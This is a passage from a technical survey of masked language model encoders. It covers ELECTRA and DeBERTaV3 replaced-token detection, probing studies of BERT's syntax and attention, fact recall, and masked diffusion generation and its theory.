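| 110 million | 82.2 | 85.1 |
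| 335 million | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The largest ELECTRA in the table also matched RoBERTa's 88.9 with less than a quarter of the computation. To find the cause, Clark and colleagues built three models that lie between BERT and ELECTRA:

| Model | Fills the blanks with | Predicts | Positions in the loss | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mostly placeholders | The token | 15% | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | Generator's tokens | The token | 15% | 82.4 |
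| ELECTRA 15% | Generator's tokens | Original or replaced | 15% | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | Generator's tokens | The token | All | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | Generator's tokens | Original or replaced | All | 85.0 |

The total gain is 2.8 points. Replacing the placeholders adds 0.2, which suggests that their absence after pre-training harms BERT only slightly. Predicting the token at every position adds 1.9, and switching from the full vocabulary to two labels adds the last 0.7. Switching to two labels first adds nothing to Replace MLM's score, and extending the loss to all positions then adds 2.6. Learning from every position therefore explains between about two thirds and nine tenths of the gain, depending on the order of the changes.

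The replacements make the extra positions useful. An ordinary masked model can copy its visible tokens, but in All-Tokens MLM any token might be a replacement, so the model has to check each one against its context before copying it.

The 0.7 points for the two labels are less certain. A rise of 5.6 points on CoLA alone would lift the eight-task average by that much, and CoLA's grammaticality judgements are close to RTD's task of judging whether each word belongs in its place. Park and colleagues took an encoder trained at a mask rate of 50% and continued training it with RTD for 100 billion tokens. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other seven tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. However, CoLA does not account for all of ELECTRA's advantage. On the official test data, the 110-million-parameter model beat BERT by 2.7 points with CoLA and by 2.0 without it.

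### DeBERTaV3 and the shared embeddings

When the generator and discriminator were the same size, sharing their embeddings raised the discriminator's GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3, and sharing all the other weights as well added only 0.1. Clark and colleagues suggest that masked prediction is especially good at training embeddings because the generator's softmax updates every entry in the vocabulary.

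He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, argue that sharing also does harm. Masked prediction pulls the embeddings of similar words together, since similar words fit the same blanks. RTD pushes them apart, since the discriminator has to tell *worm* from *fish*. He and colleagues call this a "tug-of-war" and resolve it by giving the discriminator the embeddings

$$E_D=\mathrm{sg}(E_G)+E_\Delta.$$

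Here $E_G$ is the generator's embedding table, and the stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes values forward but blocks gradients. The table of corrections $E_\Delta$ starts at zero. The masked loss updates $E_G$ and the RTD loss updates only $E_\Delta$, so the discriminator uses the generator's embeddings without changing them.

| Base-size DeBERTa | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling | 86.3 | 82.5 |
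| RTD, shared embeddings | 88.8 | 86.3 |
| RTD, separate embeddings | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| RTD, shared with stop-gradient | 89.3 | 87.2 |

Changing the objective brought a much larger gain than changing the embeddings. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, because the generator has half as many layers as the discriminator and increases the computation per step by roughly half.

He and colleagues report that the generator's loss falls faster when the embedding tables are separate, which supports the tug-of-war explanation. They also found that, with separate tables, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.45 in the generator's table and 0.02 in the discriminator's. This is weaker evidence, because an average over all pairs shows that the generator's embeddings point in a common direction, but not that similar words are closer together than unrelated ones.

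### RTD against a newer masked encoder

ModernBERT's developers reported better results than DeBERTaV3 on several benchmarks but did not disclose their training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, therefore compared the designs on the same data. They trained a French ModernBERT on the 275 billion tokens of mostly French web text used for two existing French encoders, one built like RoBERTa and one like DeBERTaV3. They averaged each score over five fine-tuning runs.

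| Design | Objective | Finding names | Question answering | PAWS-X | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Masked | 92.0 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| ModernBERT | Masked | 92.0 | 81.3 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| DeBERTaV3 | RTD | 93.4 | 83.0 | 93.1 | 84.8 |

The RTD encoder did best on every task after one pass over the training text, compared with about three for ModernBERT. Its lead on PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, is within the variation between runs. Its leads are clearer on question answering and on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

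Although RTD used data more efficiently, training the DeBERTaV3 model took about 2,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,300 for ModernBERT. Antoun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to software optimisations that DeBERTa lacked at the time. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) describe a new implementation of DeBERTa's attention that partly compensates for this. It makes training 1.6 times faster on 512-token sequences and 9.8 times faster on 2,048-token ones.

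The French comparison changes the architecture along with the objective. DeBERTa's attention handles a word's content and its position separately, which may itself help with finding names. The table in He et al. is better evidence for RTD because the architecture stays the same.

### Poor vectors for search

RTD encoders do very badly on retrieval. Shtopko and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on BEIR and BERT-base scored 38.9 after the same fine-tuning. On a broader set of embedding tasks, the French RTD encoder averaged 31.2, while the RoBERTa-style encoder trained on the same text averaged 51.7. Park and colleagues found that DeBERTaV3-base came within 1.2 points of the smaller UltraBERT on average across classification tasks, but averaged only 20.7 on retrieval, compared with UltraBERT's 45.3.

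Shtopko and colleagues blame the objective. The discriminator's top layer has to supply one yes-or-no answer per token. At *bird*, the final vector only has to record that the word fits, so it can lose the information that the word was *bird*. A search system that averages these vectors needs that information. Consistent with this, a 2024 study by Rep, Dukić and Šnajder found that ELECTRA's last layer is worse than earlier ones for judging sentence similarity. Antoun and colleagues suggested that DeBERTa's architecture was at fault, but Shtopko and colleagues point out that DeBERTa encoders trained with masking don't have the problem.

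Their remedy adds a second task. For each token, the program picks a random window of 3 to 12 tokens with that token strictly inside. A small extra network has to name the original token from the discriminator's final vectors at the window's two ends, $h_l$ and $h_r$, blended according to distance:

$$b_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,h_l+\alpha_i\,h_r,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{i-l}{r-l}.$$

For *bird* in the window *early bird catches the*, the blend is two thirds *early* and one third *the*. The method also normalises the blend. Every token near the middle of a text serves as an endpoint for some of its neighbours, so its vector has to contain information about them. SpanBERT's second loss works similarly, but only for hidden spans.

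The resulting 31-million-parameter encoder scored 86.0 on GLUE and 51.1 on MTEB, a collection of embedding tasks. A masked Ettin encoder of about the same size scored 83.5 and 50.9. CoLA and RTE, a small inference task, account for about four fifths of the GLUE lead. Shtopko and colleagues had no budget to train a version without the window task, so we can't tell from this comparison how much that task contributed. They found that giving the window task more weight raised MTEB scores and lowered GLUE scores, which suggests that the two uses still conflict to some extent.

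### The same corruption rate after saturation

Most of ELECTRA's original advantage came from making more predictions with the same amount of computation, so that advantage should disappear once training is long enough. Park and colleagues tested this with 150-million-parameter encoders trained to saturation. Because a generator often predicts the original token, they adjusted its mask rate until the share of tokens it actually changed matched the mask rate of an ordinary masked encoder. They then averaged the scores on SQuAD 2.0 and on GLUE without CoLA.

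RTD still had an advantage, which was largest at a corruption rate of about 15% and shrank towards both 3% and 50%. The number of predictions can't explain this pattern. If it did, the advantage would be largest at 3%, where the masked encoder predicts only one token in 33 and the discriminator judges every token.

Park and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to the plausibility of the replacements. A word such as *fish* gives the model more to learn from than a placeholder does. At a 3% corruption rate, too few tokens are altered for this to matter much. At 50%, the generator has so little context that its replacements are easy to spot. On this account, predicting at every position speeds up RTD training, while plausible replacements raise the final score, but only at moderate corruption rates.

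The evidence for the second benefit is less direct. Replace MLM was also trained on plausible replacements, but scored only 0.2 points higher than BERT. Plausible words may help only when the model has to detect them, or only after much longer training. Park and colleagues' comparison changes the replacements and the prediction task together, so it can't show which explanation is right. Training Replace MLM to saturation would help distinguish them. The peak also doesn't coincide with ELECTRA's usual setting, contrary to what Park and colleagues suggest, because hiding 15% of the tokens eventually replaces only about 7%.

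In a long training run, masked encoders classify best at low mask rates, where RTD's advantage nearly disappears, so an engineer can keep the masked objective and avoid RTD's damage to retrieval. RTD makes more sense when computation or text is scarce and the encoder will be used only for classification.

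## What is found inside trained encoders

Benchmark scores measure how well an encoder performs after fine-tuning, but they don't show what its vectors contain. To find out, researchers have predicted grammatical labels from the vectors, examined the attention weights, and tested whether models can fill in blanks in factual statements. Most of this work studies BERT, and much of it dates from 2019.

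### How a probe works and how it can mislead

A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors of a frozen encoder. To test whether BERT represents parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it, saves each word's vector from one layer, and trains the probe to predict *noun*, *verb* and so on. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the vectors contain enough information to predict the part of speech.

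But the probe is also trained on labels, so it may be learning the task itself. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can only identify the word *worm* can memorise that it is a noun, even if the encoder has no general representation of nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe by training an identical one on random labels. Each word in the vocabulary is given one label at random, so *worm* might be labelled an adverb wherever it occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer and more selective, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

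The control can mislead as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the model with the question. The method scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison by this measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its label, contrary to the control's assumption that the vectors contain nothing about the random labels.

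Another control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. A third, the minimum description length probe, measures how complex the probe has to be as well as how accurate it is. None of these controls shows whether the encoder uses the information. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* points out that a probe can only show that the model encodes something in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

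### Syntax trees in the distances between vectors

A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes. In *The early bird catches the worm*, *bird* and *worm* both link to *catches*, and *early* links to *bird*. *Early* and *worm* are therefore three links apart. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between BERT's vectors match these counts. Their probe is a single matrix $B$, which they fitted on newspaper sentences with trees drawn by linguists:

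$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Bigr|.$$

Here $s$ is a sentence of $|s|$ words, $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, and $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$. For a new sentence, the program computes the distance between every pair of words and connects the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

Squared distances between word vectors can exactly match the number of links between words in a parse tree. If each link is a step of length one in its own perpendicular direction, the squared distance between *early* and *worm*, which are three links apart, is 3 by Pythagoras's theorem. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, so it needs only 19 such directions. Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once the transformed vectors had 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for the original vectors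 in the larger BERT.

They also fitted a second matrix that makes the length of a word's vector reflect its depth in the tree, and used it to find the root, which is usually the main verb.

| Vectors | Correct links | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
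| Smaller BERT, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained network is the important control. It gives the probe information about words and their neighbours, but the probe recovers far fewer links from it, so most of the difference must come from what BERT learned in pre-training.

The evidence that BERT's vectors contain syntax is stronger than the evidence that BERT stores it as distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with an ordinary parser of the same size that reads the same kind of vectors. The parser recovered more syntactic links than the probe in seven of nine languages.

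### Attention heads that follow grammar

Each layer of the smaller BERT runs twelve attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. That makes 144 heads in total. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated every head as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with the linguists' tree. (Kevin Clark also led the work on ELECTRA a year later.)

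The baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance. In *catches the worm*, for example, the verb is two words to the left of its object. The table gives the best head and the best distance for several relations.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
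| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some attention heads closely track a particular grammatical relation, though no head parses whole sentences. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation slightly inflates the results, and for some relations the best head is only a little more accurate than always picking the word at a fixed distance. One head also did fairly well at coreference, picking out an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching identical words and 69% for hand-written rules.

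Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a probe that combines the heads' attention weights to measure what the heads capture together. Given ordinary word embeddings as well, the probe found the correct parent of 77% of words. It scored 30% when BERT's layers had random weights, and a small network that used embeddings and word distances but no attention scored 58%. Trained attention therefore adds a lot, but word identity and distance account for much of the score.

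In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The gradient of the loss with respect to these attention weights is very small, so changing them would hardly affect the predictions. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its usual relation doesn't apply, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one even when no word is relevant. In the head that links objects to verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator.

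### The order of the layers

Older language software first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and finally identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow much the same order.

*BERT Rediscovers the NLP Pipeline* (Tenney et al., 2019) trained a probe for each of eight tasks on a weighted sum of the vectors from all of BERT's layers. The probe learned the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which sum to one, along with the task. The average $\sum_\ell \ell\,s^{(\ell)}$ measures how deep in the network, on average, the probe found useful information. The paper also trained a series of probes that could use only the layers up to a given depth, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score. By both measures, parts of speech came first,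 followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles and finally coreference.

The two measures give different results for where this happens, however. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the improvement for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that simple patterns are enough to guess many examples in the early layers, while harder examples need more layers. A task's average depth therefore depends on how many easy examples its dataset contains, so it is risky to assign the task to a layer. Information about meaning was also spread across nearly the whole network.

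Individual sentences don't always follow the order either. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes first labelled *toronto* as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation only after identifying it as the thing someone "smoked", so a decision about meaning came before a simpler one about the type of name.

Later work has weakened the claim further. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) finds roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but reports that part-of-speech information is more spread out than the best layer suggests. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu and colleagues (2022) re-examined the original probes and concluded that the separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". They found stronger regularities when they also considered token positions, training rounds and random seeds.

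The looser claim that grammar is easiest to read from the middle layers has held up better. Hewitt and Manning's best results came from layer 7 of 12 and layer 15 of 24. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found that BERT separates four sentence patterns most clearly in layers 3 to 7.

### How a token's identity fades and returns

The training objective helps explain why the middle layers do well. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer Transformers on the same text from the same initial weights, one to predict masked tokens, one to predict the next token, and one to translate.

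One study measured how much the vector at each position revealed about the token there. It grouped each layer's vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens into 10,000 clusters, then computed the mutual information between cluster and token. In the masked model, this information fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. A second test, which checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word, gave a similar curve. The influence of neighbouring words peaked at the second layer. The model seems to replace some of the token's identity with information about its context, then use the context to reconstruct the token.

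Some information about a token's identity could survive in between, in a few directions that have little effect on the clusters, because clustering picks up the largest differences between vectors. The encoder can also recover the identity using information from other positions, as it must when a placeholder or a random word hides the original.

In the next-token model, token identity faded from layer to layer and did not return. That model has to predict *catches* at *bird*, so its top layers lose information about the current and earlier words as they gain information about the next one. Voita and colleagues suggest this is one reason masked pre-training produces better representations, though they did not test the models on downstream tasks in their experiment.

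The last layer of a masked encoder may not be the best one to use, because the loss shapes it differently from the layers below. A visible word's vector helps to predict hidden words only if a later layer attends to it. In the middle layers, training therefore favours information about the word that helps to predict its hidden neighbours, such as its grammatical role. No later layer attends to the top layer, so a vector there only has to identify its own token. When the encoder reads ordinary text, with no words hidden, the input embedding has already identified the token.

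Most of the measurements show some linguistic information declining in the top layers. In Voita and colleagues' masked model, information about a word's syntactic category declined near the top. Tenney and colleagues saw probe scores drop when they added the last one or two layers, which fits Devlin and colleagues' name-finding test. It is therefore worth trying several layers when the encoder is kept frozen. The choice matters less with fine-tuning, which can change what information the top layers keep.

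### When syntax appears during training

Probes of a finished model can't show whether its grammatical attention heads matter or are only a by-product. To study this question, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked the smaller BERT through training with three random seeds. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the best heads recovered dependency links.

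The syntactic attention score for dependency links rose sharply in a brief window and then levelled off, while the masked loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammar with pairs of sentences, began to rise sharply only after the jump in attention.

One change following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second, so they also manipulated syntactic attention directly. They added a term to the loss,

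$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j),$$

where $D(i)$ contains the words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one encourages it. The table shows the models after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Masked loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
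|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for the model to develop grammatical abilities. That is too strong if it means that the model can develop none without it, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, which scores 50 on BLiMP. Suppression also restricts access to words that are useful for reasons other than grammar, which could account for some of the damage. Still, the experiment is better evidence than a probe because it changes the attention and measures the effect on behaviour.

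Encouraging syntactic attention throughout training didn't help either: it left BLiMP scores unchanged and lowered GLUE by 15 points. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which emerges at around 6,000 steps when they suppress syntactic attention. They suggest that this strategy treats the text more like an unordered collection of words, as a model trained on Sinha and colleagues' shuffled sentences would have to.

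Brief suppression might then help by giving the other strategy time to develop, but the gain in the last row is tiny and was no longer significant after longer training. Timing had a larger effect, with models doing worst when Chen and colleagues lifted the suppression during the transition at around 6,000 steps. After a much longer suppression, the jump in syntactic attention never happened.

### Recalling facts from blanks

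A masked model can also answer factual questions without a probe or fine-tuning. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, a test built from collections of facts. A template turns each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as *Dante was born in \_\_\_*, and the model is right if it ranks the correct token first.

*Entities as Experts* (2020) lists fact-recall scores for both sizes of BERT. On T-REx, a set of facts matched to Wikipedia text, the smaller model got 31.1% right and the larger one 32.3%. On Google-RE, which covers people's births and deaths, they got 9.8% and 10.5%. Tripling the number of parameters made little difference. An answer counts as right only if it ranks first among thousands of candidates, so the models recall some facts, but they are unreliable as a source.

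A model can score well without knowing a particular fact, for example by guessing from the name alone that someone called Giuseppe Rossi was born in Italy. A stricter version of the test, LAMA-UHN, leaves out questions that are easy to guess. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) describes how other researchers have added negation and misleading context. If a model fills *Birds can \_\_\_* and *Birds cannot \_\_\_* with the same word, it is probably relying on association.

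A model may store a fact but fail to produce it from one template, so *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge. Varying the wording raised BERT's scores significantly, as did adding relevant passages, although a test with passages also measures reading comprehension.

Comparing models is even harder. *CoLAKE* (2020) restricts all models to a shared vocabulary of about 18,000 tokens and reports 32.5% on T-REx for the smaller BERT but 24.7% for the smaller RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa does better on GLUE. It may have helped BERT that Wikipedia made up a much larger share of its training text. The format also puts next-token models at a disadvantage, because they can't use the words after a blank.

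### Newer encoders and decoders

Few researchers have repeated these layer-by-layer studies on encoders such as ModernBERT, and *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (September 2026) observes that such work has rarely gone beyond BERT. In the broadest recent comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, mostly decoders. The encoders were BERT-base, BERT-large and DeBERTaV3-large.

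One set of probes predicted a word's dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*, and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense. In English, the linear probes recovered inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy in almost every layer. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, so memorising words can't explain the result. Accuracy on the dictionary form started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in the encoders.

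The fall matches the first half of Voita and colleagues' account, but Li and Subramani don't describe a recovery near the output. Their encoder average includes DeBERTaV3, which was trained only to detect replaced tokens and so didn't have to reconstruct words near the output. Averaging it with BERT could hide a recovery in BERT. The dictionary form is also a different target from the exact token.

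Selectivity for the dictionary form, meaning the probes' accuracy on that task minus their accuracy on random labels, was close to zero. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the probes mostly relied on surface correlations, but it may only reflect a weak control. If a vector identifies *walked* perfectly, a probe can recover both the word's dictionary form and its random label, so the two accuracies are equally high and selectivity is zero.

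Researchers still use Hewitt and Manning's probe on large decoders. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies it with 64 dimensions and scores each grammatical relation separately, so that results on common relations don't hide results on difficult ones. BERT's attention heads are less likely to have exact counterparts in ModernBERT, because many of ModernBERT's layers let a token attend only to nearby tokens. A head that links distant mentions of the same person has to be in one of the other layers.

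For Ettin, which follows ModernBERT's design, most of the evidence so far comes from behaviour. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tests models on phrases such as *let alone* and *much less*, which place two things on a scale, as in *He can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose*. The smaller BERT averaged 48.7, apparently no better than guessing, while an Ettin encoder with 400 million parameters averaged 92.5. The one-billion-parameter Ettin encoder scored only 76.6, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

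During training, the 400-million-parameter encoder and a one-billion-parameter Ettin decoder each improved suddenly on plausible sentences without a matching improvement on implausible ones. Both may have relied partly on world knowledge to identify the more extreme item. Weller and colleagues trained each Ettin encoder alongside a matching decoder, so probing every layer of such a pair would be a good way to test whether the masked objective causes a token's identity to return near the output.

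## From filling blanks to generating text

A masked model gives probabilities for the word in a blank, but not directly for a whole text. A decoder gives the probability of a whole text as the product of its next-token probabilities, by the chain rule of probability. It can also generate text by sampling one token after another. A masked model needs additional methods to do either, and work on such methods led to masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in a fully masked sequence.

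### Two blanks at once

Suppose the blanks in *They flew to \_\_\_ \_\_\_* are filled by *New York* in half of texts and *Los Angeles* in the other half. A masked model with perfect predictions gives *New* and *Los* a probability of 0.5 each in the first blank, and *York* and *Angeles* 0.5 each in the second. Because it predicts each blank separately, it can't represent that *New* goes with *York*. If a program draws the two words independently from these predictions, it writes *New Angeles* a quarter of the time and *Los York* another quarter.

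Taking the most probable word in each blank can also produce a wrong name. Suppose the true probabilities are 45% for *Los Angeles*, 30% for *New York* and 25% for *New Orleans*. The most probable first word is *New*, at 55%, and the most probable second word is *Angeles*, at 45%, so the program writes *New Angeles* every time.

More training can't remove this error, because it remains even when every prediction is exact. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, call it "parallelization error" and distinguish it from the error that comes from learning on limited data. In the first example, each correct pair gets a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which adds 0.69 nats to the loss (a nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). The obvious remedy is to fill one blank first and use that word to predict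 the other, so that after *New* the model can predict *York* with certainty.

### Predictions that contradict each other

When a program fills blanks one at a time, the probability it gives a text can depend on the order. Suppose that, with both blanks empty, the model gives *New* a probability of 0.5, and then gives *York* 0.8 once *New* is in place. The pair gets 0.40. If the program fills the second blank first, the model gives *York* 0.3 and then *New* 0.95, so the same pair gets 0.285. A single joint distribution over texts would give the same result in either order. Training doesn't enforce this consistency, because the network computes each prediction from a different input. A decoder avoids the conflict by using only one order.

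Predictions can conflict even when only one word is missing at a time. For any two words $a$ and $b$ in the first blank and $c$ and $d$ in the second, a joint distribution requires

$$\frac{p(a\mid c)\,p(b\mid d)}{p(b\mid c)\,p(a\mid d)}=\frac{p(c\mid a)\,p(d\mid b)}{p(d\mid a)\,p(c\mid b)},$$

since both sides equal the same ratio of joint probabilities. If a model's predictions break this equation, no joint distribution fits them all. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, cite several studies of such incompatible predictions in masked models, including work by Young and colleagues (2022) and by Hennigen and Kim (2023).

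### Scoring a text one word at a time

Researchers still need to compare whole sentences, for example to test grammar or to choose among a speech recogniser's guesses. The usual substitute for a probability is the sum of logarithms already described for BLiMP. Salazar and colleagues (2020) set it out for models such as BERT in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, under the name pseudo-log-likelihood:

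$$\mathrm{PLL}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with only token $i$ hidden. A sentence of 20 tokens needs 20 masked copies, while a decoder scores it in one pass.

The resulting score measures how well the words of a text fit together but can miss how common the text is, so it isn't the logarithm of a probability. In the example with two cities, each word is certain once the other is visible, so both sentences score zero, which would correspond to a probability of 1 for each. They would still score zero if one city were nine times as common as the other.

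Rare names, and rare words that the tokeniser splits, therefore look probable, because the model can predict each part from the others. A decoder, in contrast, has to predict *Hong* without seeing *Kong*. This effect matters little when two sentences differ by one common word, as most BLiMP pairs do, but it can make comparisons misleading when the sentences contain different names or have different lengths.

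### Generating by repeated refilling

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, generated text from BERT by repeatedly refilling the same positions. The program starts with a row of placeholders, picks a position, hides the token there and draws a new one from BERT's probabilities. It then does the same at another position. Because the program draws only one token at a time, each new token depends on all the others currently in the text.

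Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling. If the model's predictions are consistent with a single joint distribution, the program eventually produces each text in proportion to its probability under that distribution. Otherwise, the proportions can depend on the order in which the program visits the positions. BERT was also never trained on fully masked sequences, so its first predictions are poor.

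"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Once the text contains *New York*, if the program hides one of the two words, the other leads it to fill in the same word again. To reach *Los Angeles*, it would first have to write *Los York* or *New Angeles*. Cai and Shi prove a general version of this for texts of two distinct kinds. If every mask leaves at least $v$ tokens visible and those tokens identify the kind well, the chance that one refill changes the kind is at most $2e^{-cv}$, where $c$ depends on how clearly they identify it. The bound holds even for an ideal program that redraws all the hidden tokens jointly.

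### Mode blindness

Training has a similar weakness. If a collection is half computer code and half prose, a model might give code a probability of 90% and still model each kind of text perfectly. Cai and Shi call these kinds modes, and they call the loss's insensitivity to wrong proportions between them "mode blindness". They assume that all the model's predictions come from one joint distribution, so the problem is separate from inconsistency between predictions.

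Let $w$ be the true share of code, $\lambda$ the model's share, and $\beta$ the true probability of code given the visible tokens. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability of code in the same context is

$$\beta_\lambda=\frac{\frac{\lambda}{w}\,\beta}{\frac{\lambda}{w}\,\beta+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-w}\,(1-\beta)}.$$

The extra loss from the wrong share is the divergence between the two beliefs:

$$\beta\log\frac{\beta}{\beta_\lambda}+(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta_\lambda}.$$

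With $w=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the model's odds on code are nine times too high in every context, but this matters less as the context becomes clearer.

| What the visible tokens suggest | True probability of code | Model's probability of code | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 90% | 0.51 |
| Almost certainly code | 99% | 99.9% | 0.013 |
| Almost certainly prose | 1% | 8.3% | 0.055 |

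If code-like and prose-like contexts are equally common, the average penalty is 0.034 nats at 99% certainty and about a hundred times smaller at 99.99%. Cai and Shi prove that the penalty is proportional, up to constant factors, to the average of $\beta(1-\beta)$, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the mode given the visible tokens.

Measured over whole texts, the model's error is always 0.51 nats. When the context is 99% clear, 0.477 of those nats come from the model's wrong estimate of how often each kind of context occurs. The masked loss leaves out that part because it is conditioned on the visible tokens.

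In BERT's training, about 435 of 512 tokens were visible, which is nearly always enough to tell code from prose. Learning the wrong proportions of code and prose would do little harm in an encoder that classifies finished texts, but it matters when the model has to generate text from scratch and choose which kind to produce.

Masks that leave very few tokens visible restore the missing signal. Cai and Shi show this on artificial sequences of 63 tokens from two equally common modes. They trained only the model's mode weight, which started at 0.4, and fixed everything else at its correct value. When every mask left 31 tokens visible, the predicted time to halve the error was 1.1 billion steps, and the error had not halved after 100,000. When one mask in ten left only one token visible, halving the error took 776 steps, compared with a predicted 770.

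This repair covers only the proportions of the modes. To guarantee that the joint distribution is close to the true one, some masks must hide the whole text and the loss must score all the hidden tokens jointly. If a share $\pi_0$ of the masks hides the whole text, an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ keeps the total-variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2\pi_0)}$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. The guarantee doesn't apply to the usual loss, which scores each token separately. With everything hidden, that loss penalizes a model for writing *New* too often, but it can't distinguish a model that writes *New York* from one that writes *New Angeles*.

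### Drawing the mask rate from 0 to 1

Masked diffusion models train at every mask rate, so they see nearly empty texts as well as nearly complete ones. For each sequence, the program draws a rate $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $r$, and divides the summed loss by $r$. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, write the loss as

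$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right].$$

With $r$ fixed at 0.15, this loss equals BERT's up to a constant factor. R²MAE also draws mask rates at random, but it uses a narrower range and trains encoders.

The weight $1/r$ turns the loss into a statement about whole texts. The argument starts from the chain rule, which works in any order:

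1. Reveal the $L$ tokens of a text in a random order, predicting each one from those already visible. The sum of the losses is minus the logarithm of the text's probability in that order.
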